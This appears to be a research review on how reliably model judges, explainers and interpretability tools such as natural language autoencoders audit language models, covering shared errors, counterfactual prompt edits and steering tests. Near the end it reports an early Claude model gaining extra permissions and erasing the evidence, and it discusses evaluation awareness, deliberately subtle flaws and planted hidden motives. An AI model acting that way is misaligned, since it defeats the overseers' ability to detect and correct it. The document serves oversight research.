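When human grades are scarce, an auditor may trust a claim because an explainer makes it, a judge model accepts it and the subject confirms it when asked. Their agreement is strong evidence only if the three models rarely make the same mistake. Suppose an explainer reads activations from a conversation about a bank robbery and reports that the subject is thinking of a gun. If the explainer guessed this because robberies in its training text usually involve guns, a judge trained on similar text will probably rate the guess as plausible.

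### False agreement and its limits

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts. For a given false claim, let E₁ be 1 if model 1 accepts it and 0 if not, and define E₂ in the same way for model 2. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. By the definition of covariance,

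FA = p₁p₂ + Cov(E₁, E₂)

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 is √(p(1 − p)). With ρ for the error correlation, this gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the other term is the extra overlap from correlation. Two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, and if their error rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable:

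max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, they falsely agree in 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of cases. A correlation of 0.28 between their errors adds 0.28 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 1.8 percentage points.

| Error correlation | False agreement | Better model's errors exposed by disagreement | Factor by which agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true |
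|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 200 |
| 0.28 | 2.3% | 53% | 43 |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 5% | 0% | 20 |

The last column assumes that both models accept every true claim. The better model's acceptance alone then multiplies the odds by 20, so at the maximum correlation the other model's agreement adds nothing.

### Fifteen models judging the same claims

The correlation of 0.28 is an average from Gorbett and colleagues' experiments. They gave the same true and false claims from five datasets to 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims included simple facts, popular misconceptions and statements about film reviews. For each model, they recorded the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true, and trained two kinds of probe on its activations. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations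 for true and false claims, and a logistic probe fits a weight to each number in the activation.

The models' own answers were biased towards "Yes", which by itself raises false agreement. The researchers therefore adjusted the cutoffs so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. False agreement was then 13.3% for the models' answers and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. The part expected by chance was 9.3% for the answers and 5.4% for the probes, while the part due to correlation was similar, at 4.0% and 3.7%. So the probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled claims.

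Researchers often choose a checker from a different model family, hoping it will make different mistakes. With mass-mean probes, this lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

Part of the explanation is that two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. The next table leaves them out.

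| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | Chance part | Correlated part | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.30 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.38 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Even in this fairer comparison, using models from different families reduces false agreement by about one percentage point at best, because correlation accounts for only about half of it. The researchers found no clear benefit when they also matched the models by size. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than knowing which companies made the models.

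### Asking about a claim and its complement

Measuring false agreement directly requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test that doesn't require this knowledge. The researcher pairs each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true, and asks both models about each claim separately. For example, one claim could be that 61 is less than 72, and its complement that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

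| What both models accept | Is there a shared error? | What the researcher sees without the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Yes | A contradiction |
| Only the false claim | Yes | Two consistent models that agree |
| Only the true claim | No | Two consistent models that agree |

Suppose the two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, of which the test reveals 6%. The researchers call this minimum the consistency floor.

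The test misses consistent mistakes because they look the same as correct answers. No other statistic computed from the same unlabelled answers can detect them either. If someone swapped which claim in a pair was true, agreement on the truth would become false agreement, but the models' answers would be unchanged. Without labels, the only guaranteed upper limit on false agreement is how often both models accept the same claim, whether true or false. For the probes, this limit was typically between 56% and 99%, while actual false agreement was between 0% and 15%.

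Estimating error rates from patterns of agreement can also be misleading. Dawid–Skene, a standard method, assumes that errors are independent given the true answer. On the film reviews, its estimated upper limit on false agreement was too low for about two-thirds of the model pairs.

The floor is lowest for models that rarely contradict themselves. After the models' answers were adjusted for their "Yes" bias, the floor revealed 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, it revealed only 5% for mass-mean probes trained on both claims of each pair. In 73% of the false agreements there, both probes had classified the false claim as true and the true claim as false. Probes trained on only one claim from each pair contradicted themselves more often, and the floor rose to 20%. Training a model to be consistent can therefore prevent this test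 from detecting its errors.

An auditor could ask two explainers whether a subject's activations carry a trace of the word "moon", and then whether they carry no such trace. Replacing the second question with one about "sun" would not work, because the activations might carry traces of both words or neither, and the guarantee holds only for true complements.

The auditor can start by checking by hand the agreed claims where the less confident model was closest to its cutoff. When the agreed claims in Gorbett and colleagues' data were ranked this way, 23% of the top tenth were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. The ranking needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes, and it did better than a detector trained on labelled false agreements from other datasets.

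### Whether better models share more errors

Two groups, using different measures, found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard with four-option questions, pairs of models from a set of 71 did this 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with more options per question, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

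The researchers then estimated how this agreement depends on the models' accuracy and which companies made them. On HELM, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time when both are wrong. This falls to about 52% for two models that are each one standard deviation less accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only two points on HELM and seven on the Hugging Face leaderboard. This measure doesn't include how often both models are wrong, and it is useless for yes-or-no claims because they have only one wrong answer.

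Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance given their accuracies:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree 91% of the time, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The researchers' version, called CAPA, also uses the probabilities the models give to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used.

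Both groups also found that shared errors distort grades. A judge without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Qwen2.5-72B graded 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that all nine judges they tested gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves.

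Newer models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with reference answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of pairs, but their average error correlation was 0.56. Five small open-weight judges averaged 66% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.20. Among the most capable judges, the correlation was about the same across companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a highly capable judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

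The formula for false agreement, applied to these figures, here gives the share of pairs on which both judges choose the wrong response. Two judges with error rates of 8% and a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs and disagree on 6.5%. If an open-weight judge with an error rate of 34% and a correlation of 0.07 replaced one of them, both would be wrong on about 3.6% of pairs and disagree on 35%. Using the weaker judge would leave fewer errors hidden by agreement, but someone would have to settle about five times as many disagreements.

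Wrong reference answers could explain part of this pattern. When a benchmark's answer is wrong, accurate judges all appear to make the same mistake. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong and the judges' real errors are independent. Two judges that appear to be 92% accurate would then have an error correlation of about 0.43, while one of them and a judge that appears to be 66% accurate would have a correlation of about 0.1. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the reference answers at random barely affected the correlation among their open-weight judges. But those judges make so many real errors that a few false ones matter little, so wrong answers could still have a larger effect on the most accurate judges. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for Gorbett and colleagues' results, because the probes' errors were more correlated on carefully curated facts than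 on the dataset with the noisiest labels.

Difficult questions also make errors coincide. Suppose two models never err on the easy half of a set of claims and each err 20% of the time on the hard half, independently of each other. Each has an overall error rate of 10%, but they err together on 2% of claims, twice the 1% expected if their errors were independent across the whole set. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that allows questions to differ in difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

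However, the statistical model estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a shared blind spot can be counted as difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation among them reappeared when other companies' models were added. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

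Why models' errors are correlated doesn't affect whether to trust their agreement, because the formula uses the total correlation, but it does affect the choice of remedy. If models fail together because they learned the same misconception, a model with different training may help. If the questions are hard for every model, the researcher needs better evidence or a human expert.

### How many votes a panel is worth

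Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of k judges has an error variable with variance σ², and every pair of judges has correlation φ. The variance of their average error is

(σ² / k) · [1 + (k − 1)φ]

For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. With that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

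All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were all wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On another dataset, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes made little difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

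Some of these items have no clear answer, so the judges may sometimes have agreed with a reasonable minority of people. That explains at most part of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Using judges from different model families offered little protection here too. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

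Model family matters more on some tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used model judges to check product data for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

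The number of effective votes describes how much averaging reduces random variation in the error. It doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and it depends on what counts as an error. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same kinds of task as Kohli. The panel was worth about two votes when judgments were counted as right or wrong against a single answer, and between 2.3 and 3.8 people when the measure was how closely the judges' votes matched the spread of human opinion on each item. They also found that replacing one or two strong but redundant judges with weaker ones could make a small panel more diverse and more accurate.

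### A different kind of judge with the same errors

All these judges are language models that generate text, so a judge that works differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two classifier-like models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on human-graded essays, dialogues and answers. Jev and Decider return a probability for each permitted grade and write no text.

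The researchers took the 12 errors that Jev was most confident about in each of seven sets of items, 84 in all, and checked how the three language models had graded the same items. Of these 252 grades, 96.0% were the same wrong grade that Jev gave. To estimate how often the grades would match if the models' errors were independent, they measured how often each language model gave that wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and human grade. The rate was 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models repeated the errors nearly as often.

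This limits a common way to save money, in which a cheap judge grades everything and passes only its uncertain cases to an expensive one. The cheap judge's confident errors go uncorrected, and the expensive judge would have repeated most of them. With Jev as the cheap judge and the three original language models as the expensive ones, this arrangement beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the most favourable cutoffs.

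Some of the overlap may come from the human grades. In the sets with several human graders, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where those graders disagreed. The judges may also be more alike than they appear, since a different output format doesn't guarantee different knowledge or tendencies. The Decider is fine-tuned from the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and its released training code uses an OpenAI model to label some examples. Jev's training data are not public.

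### What carries over to explanations of activations

The formula for false agreement applies to any two models that accept or reject the same claims, including claims about a subject's activations. The measured correlations may not apply to claims about activations, because these studies tested claims about the world and grades for text. Gorbett and colleagues did read activations, but they used them to test whether a model treated a statement as true, and did not ask another model to describe what the activations contained. They also warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written, which is what a judge of explanations does.

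Explainers can also make the same errors for other reasons. Two verbalizers may have been trained on the same questions and answers, or on summaries written by the same model. If an explainer and a judge have both learned a published result, they can agree on it even if it is wrong, as could happen with the doubtful "previous-token head" in Haklay and colleagues' tests.

If the subject model misreads its input, two good explainers will both report the misreading. Comparing their reports with the input text would wrongly count their agreement as a shared error.

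Free-text answers complicate the measurement in another way. Two explainers can both miss the secret word "moon" while one answers "cloud" and the other "book". Their disagreement warns the researcher, so this is not false agreement. For open questions, the rate becomes

FA = P(both wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

Kim and colleagues' measure is the last factor. Two explainers with very high error rates could still have little false agreement if they make up different things, but they could have a lot if both tend to name the same few words.

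Existing interpretability data give only indirect evidence about shared errors. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), evaluators had to find the text that didn't activate a feature among texts that did. Across 56 features, the scores of QwQ-32B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a correlation of 0.91, and each model's scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with a human evaluator's. Overall scores rise and fall together whenever some features are easier than others, so these correlations don't show how often two models chose the same wrong text.

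### An experiment with several explainers

To measure the errors that explainers share, a researcher would need several explainers that read the same activations, and the contents of those activations would have to be known.

1. **Fix the right answers without using a model.** Dingeto's invented stories would do this for small subjects, with probes to check which details the activation holds. Planted facts would extend the test to larger subjects. Labels written by a language model would be a poor reference, because mistakes like those that Li, Guo and colleagues found in such labels can create shared errors that aren't real.

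2. **Train explainers from several families.** At least three families with two or more models each would avoid the imbalance in Gorbett and colleagues' data. Some explainers should train on the same example explanations and others on separately written ones, to show whether shared training material raises the correlation. A crossed design with several subjects would show whether the result depends on the subject.

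3. **Ask every explainer about the same claims.** Some false claims should fit the rest of the story, such as a compass in a forest, and others should be arbitrary. Each claim also needs a complement. The explainer should give a probability for each claim, so that the researcher can correct for a bias towards "Yes". Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that scoring each possible answer in this way separated right from wrong answers better than four other methods. Asking the oracle to write down its confidence as a number gave no useful signal.

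4. **Replace the activations.** The researcher repeats the questions with activations from unrelated stories, much as Lek and colleagues compared matching explanations with mismatched ones. If two explainers still accept the same false claims, they probably share expectations about stories. If they do so only with the right activations, they probably misread the same information.

5. **Test the judges separately.** Each judge grades the claims from the story alone, then again after reading an explanation. Errors that it makes both times may be ones it shares with the explainer. Errors that appear only after it reads the explanation show that the explainer has persuaded it. The judges should include models that did not write any of the explanations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compared feature labels by Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini while keeping the scorer fixed, which isolates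 the effect of changing the explainer. But the scorer was also Gemini Flash, so it may have accepted mistakes in its own labels.

For each pair of models, the researcher would then report both error rates, the error correlation and false agreement. If false agreement is 2.3%, measuring it to within one percentage point takes about 900 false claims, preferably from different stories. The researcher would need to report results for arbitrary and plausible claims separately, because a low correlation on arbitrary claims could hide a high one on the plausible claims that an auditor is most likely to believe.

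## Testing explanations by intervening on the subject

Agreement among models is weak evidence if they share errors, so a researcher may prefer to check an explanation against what the subject does. The researcher derives a prediction from the explanation, changes the subject's input or activations, and measures the result. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of the model's features suggested that it first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with a California one, the model answered "Sacramento", which a wrong explanation probably would not have predicted.

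### How CHIVE finds a behaviour and its cause

*Would this change your answer?* automates such tests for prompts. Its pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works as follows:

1. The subject answers each prompt 30 times. For the evaluation data, the researchers used 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
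3. An agent built on Opus edits the prompt to test possible causes, making 5 to 15 edits per behaviour. The subject answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the fixed question for every reply.
4. Opus writes an explanation, then scores in separate calls how well the experiments support it. The researchers keep only investigations with high scores.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so the inputs 10 and 2 give whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9.

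| Edit to the prompt | Replies with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added on what the two inputs do | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

The last row rules out the surrounding code as the cause. The other rows suggest that Gemma relied on a pair of names that sound like limits, and neither name had much effect alone.

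With 30 replies per prompt, the difference between two rates has a standard error of at most 13 percentage points. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, the measured rate will move by 50 points or more only about once in 7,000 tries. With ten replies per prompt, a change that large occurs about 4% of the time. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reused CHIVE with ten replies to produce training data, where some wrong labels matter less than in an evaluation.

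### Where a model still judges the outcome

The researchers argue that their labels are valid however capable the investigating agent is, because the labels come from measured changes in behaviour. But Sonnet decides whether each reply shows the behaviour, so its errors affect the measurements. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same before and after an edit, then

observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

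A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 would turn a true change of 50 points into 42.5. Constant error rates like these make effects look smaller but can't create one. An edit that changes how the subject words its replies is a bigger problem, because it can also change the judge's error rates. For example, the fixed question about Gemma's mistake mentions the "max" parameter. A judge that took this literally would answer "No" after the renaming even if Gemma made the same mistake about "a" and "b". Sonnet apparently didn't take it literally, since it still found the mistake in 57% of replies about "upper" and "lower".

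Models also choose which behaviours to investigate and which edits to try, and they filter the results. This affects which questions enter the evaluation, but not the measured outcome of an edit.

### Predicting what an edit will do

The researchers used these experiments to test explainers. From each investigation, they took up to two edits that had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 points and up to two that had changed it by no more than 15. They turned each edit into a claim that it would change the rate by at least 30 points. They then filtered out vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that didn't reproduce, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

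A predictor model read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with labelled features. Each NLA or SAE call covered up to 32 tokens. The predictor couldn't change the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives the AUROC for three predictors.

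| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same with either Qwen3-8B as the subject or the unfiltered set of 4,433 claims about Gemma. Varying the number of calls and tokens changed Opus's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without any gain.

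All three tools had helped in earlier tests on planted behaviours. In one test, reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned Claude model in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without the NLA succeeded in under 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

### Why the tools added nothing

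The researchers argue that a planted behaviour stands out because it often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor can already read. To help the predictor, the tools would have to report whether that thing caused the behaviour, which they seldom did. Among 479 claims where the edit mattered, the NLA's text explicitly linked cause and behaviour for only three.

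Weaker hints were more common. A judge found text supporting the proposed cause for 47% of the claims where the edit mattered and 30% of those where it didn't. But adding these hints to predictions made from the conversation alone raised AUROC by only 0.001.

The NLA did change Opus's answers, mostly towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. One likely reason is that Opus treated a cause's absence from the NLA's explanation as evidence against that cause, although the NLA's explanations rarely include causes.

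Sometimes the NLA gave a plausible but wrong cause. A user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The NLA's text described Gemma as listing famous streamers, and xQc is one. After reading it, Opus lowered its probability that the default mattered from 0.56 to 0.32.

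A subject's explanations of itself had a similar problem. The researchers trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour in free text, then gave the explanations to other models to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Such a test therefore needs several predictors, including one that already does well without the explanation.

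### Questions that behaviour cannot settle

*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about CHIVE, cautions that its evaluation is only a stand-in for how auditors use these tools. Anyone who can query the subject could run the edits directly. The behaviours tested are also fairly simple, and a more sophisticated one, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer representation in the activations.

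One of the researchers adds that the tools should be most useful where a model's behaviour can't settle the question. For example, a model might avoid serious harm only because it suspects it is being tested, and it is hard to build a realistic scenario in which it could do such harm. A model might also knowingly give answers with subtle flaws that people can't recognise.

This is a reasonable defence, but it means the tools are most useful in cases where nobody can easily check them. Šekrst and Geld make a similar criticism of the advice to treat NLA explanations as hypotheses and verify them by other means. In their view, the advice works best for ordinary behaviour and fails for hidden motives, which there may be no other way to verify.

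But claims about a model's beliefs often imply something testable. Bazzani and Mossing describe a case where an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra permissions, then removed the evidence. NLA explanations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. If that was the reason, the model should clean up less often when it believes nobody will look. The CHIVE researchers recommend running such experiments where possible, and conclude that without them, a causal claim based on a tool's output should count only as suggestive evidence.

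### Changing a rhyme by editing its explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA explanation by changing the subject's activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's text for the line break between the two lines already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had planned the rhyme.

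The researchers changed the explanation's references to rabbits into references to mice, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. They added the difference Δ between the two to Claude's activation h at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of this intervention, called steering. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

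Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 when the NLA read a layer known to hold the plan. In Opus, the plan may be spread over several tokens or lie mainly in another layer.

The result shows that a change at the line break can alter a word that Claude writes later. It's weaker evidence that Claude had planned "rabbit" there. Even if the verbalizer had only guessed "rabbit" from the carrot, the difference between the two texts would still contain "mouse", and adding that difference could still make Claude write "mouse".

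A second experiment partly avoided this problem. A system prompt indicated that Claude would earn a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the NLA's text so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steering with the difference made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector. The edit didn't name the answer, so promoting a word can't easily explain the result. Šekrst and Geld point out that Claude might have responded to the vector as it would to a new instruction, so the result doesn't establish that the original activation contained a belief about rewards. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

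### Controls for steering

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used more controls. Reasoning models often stop to doubt their work and start a new paragraph with a word such as "Wait". Vitenko trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and edited only the part of each explanation that predicted the next text. One edited version predicted doubt and the other predicted that the solution would continue. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt after a single, weak intervention.

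| Added to the activation | Before "Wait" | Before an ordinary paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.5% | 8.8% |
| Random vector of the same length | 94.1% | 6.5% |
| Edit that predicts doubt | 96.7% | 35.1% |
| Edit that predicts continuation | 74.2% | 6.5% |

The opposite edits show that not every disturbance of this size has the same effect. The weak setting matters because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. However, Vitenko didn't test handwritten text with no NLA explanation behind it. If such text worked equally well, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn English into useful vectors, but not that the verbalizer had read the activation correctly. The NLA's reconstructions of activations from reasoning were poor, with an FVE of 0.30, so successful steering doesn't require an accurate description.

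Steering through an NLA's own reconstructor isn't fully independent of the verbalizer, because the two were trained together. In Dingeto's small models, such pairs gave some words meanings that only the pair shared. The subject's behaviour is a partial check on this, because the subject was never trained with the NLA. If "mouse" had been a code for something else, there would have been no reason for Claude to write about a mouse. But the test covers only the words that the researcher edits.

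As a stronger check, Vitenko also built a steering vector without the NLA, using the difference between Qwen's average activations before "Wait" and before ordinary paragraphs. At the same strength on 150 questions, this vector removed 91% of the paragraphs that began with doubt, and an average of the NLA's continue edits removed 90%. This supports the ordinary reading of the edit. However, the NLA's direction shortened the reasoning by 55%, compared with 27% for the other vector, so it also changed something that the edited text didn't mention.

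### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message that got a Russian reply contained the word "vodka", which might have suggested Russian, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with "champagne". Claude still replied in Russian, so "vodka" was not necessary to trigger the switch.

They then examined five conversations in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the NLA's text mentioned the language Claude would switch to well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A general habit of mentioning foreign languages on the NLA's part can't explain this match.

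The explainer could still have contributed by recovering the English phrasing from the activations and inferring the language on its own. A researcher could test this by giving the same messages to a version of Claude that replies in English. If the NLA still mentioned Russian equally often, those mentions would be poor evidence of what caused the switch. The five conversations aren't enough to tell, because Claude switched language in all of them.

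The NLA's text led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They found examples with the prompt translated into English but the response still in the original language. These examples are evidence independent of the NLA and make the proposed cause much more credible. Retraining without them would test that cause directly.

It is less clear that the researchers needed an NLA to think of this cause. The CHIVE researchers described the behaviour to older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 ranked this kind of faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 included it in its first three guesses in six of ten. But the people who wrote the description knew the answer, which may have made it easier to guess.

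### Suspicion that Claude does not state

There is no such record for checking an NLA's report that Claude privately suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether these reports became more or less common when they should. The NLA explained 50 random tokens from Claude's replies in each conversation, and the conversation counted as showing suspicion if a grader found suspicion in any of the explanations. Anthropic reports that 26% of conversations showed suspicion on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

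These percentages don't measure how strongly Claude suspects a test, and the counting rule magnifies small differences. If each explanation has an independent chance q of a false report, the chance of at least one among 50 is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

A q of only 0.6% gives 26%. The researchers estimated the noise level at about 4%, based on 2 of 50 internal coding conversations, but a sample that small is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Noise may also be higher on benchmarks, where the text resembles a test.

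The researchers also steered Claude towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the NLA's reports of that idea became more or less common as expected on all six evaluations they tried. This shows that the NLA responds to the idea when it is in the activations. But the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have just described the vector. Its reports without steering could still be wrong.

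For the third check, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The NLA's reports of suspicion became less common or stayed equally common on all 11, although several differences were within the noise. This rules out the possibility that the NLA reports suspicion at a fixed rate regardless of its input.

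The rewriting doesn't rule out that the NLA reacts to a test's format, because it removed the lettered options and exam style along with whatever made Claude suspicious. Some of the reports that counted as suspicion mentioned the format, such as "a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a science benchmark). Šekrst and Geld make the same objection to all three checks, since a state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way.

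### Separating a test from the look of a test

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) showed how much format can matter. A standard probe learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests using Llama-3.1-8B's activations. A second probe was also trained on casual text from a test dataset and on ordinary requests that a model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

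| Prompt | Standard probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual text from a test dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary request | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary request rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe detected the format. Devbunova concludes that the second probe detected whether a prompt was an evaluation, but it might have detected which source the text came from, since its training and test examples came from the same four sources. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a later study of open models, also uses rewritten prompts to control for superficial features of benchmarks.

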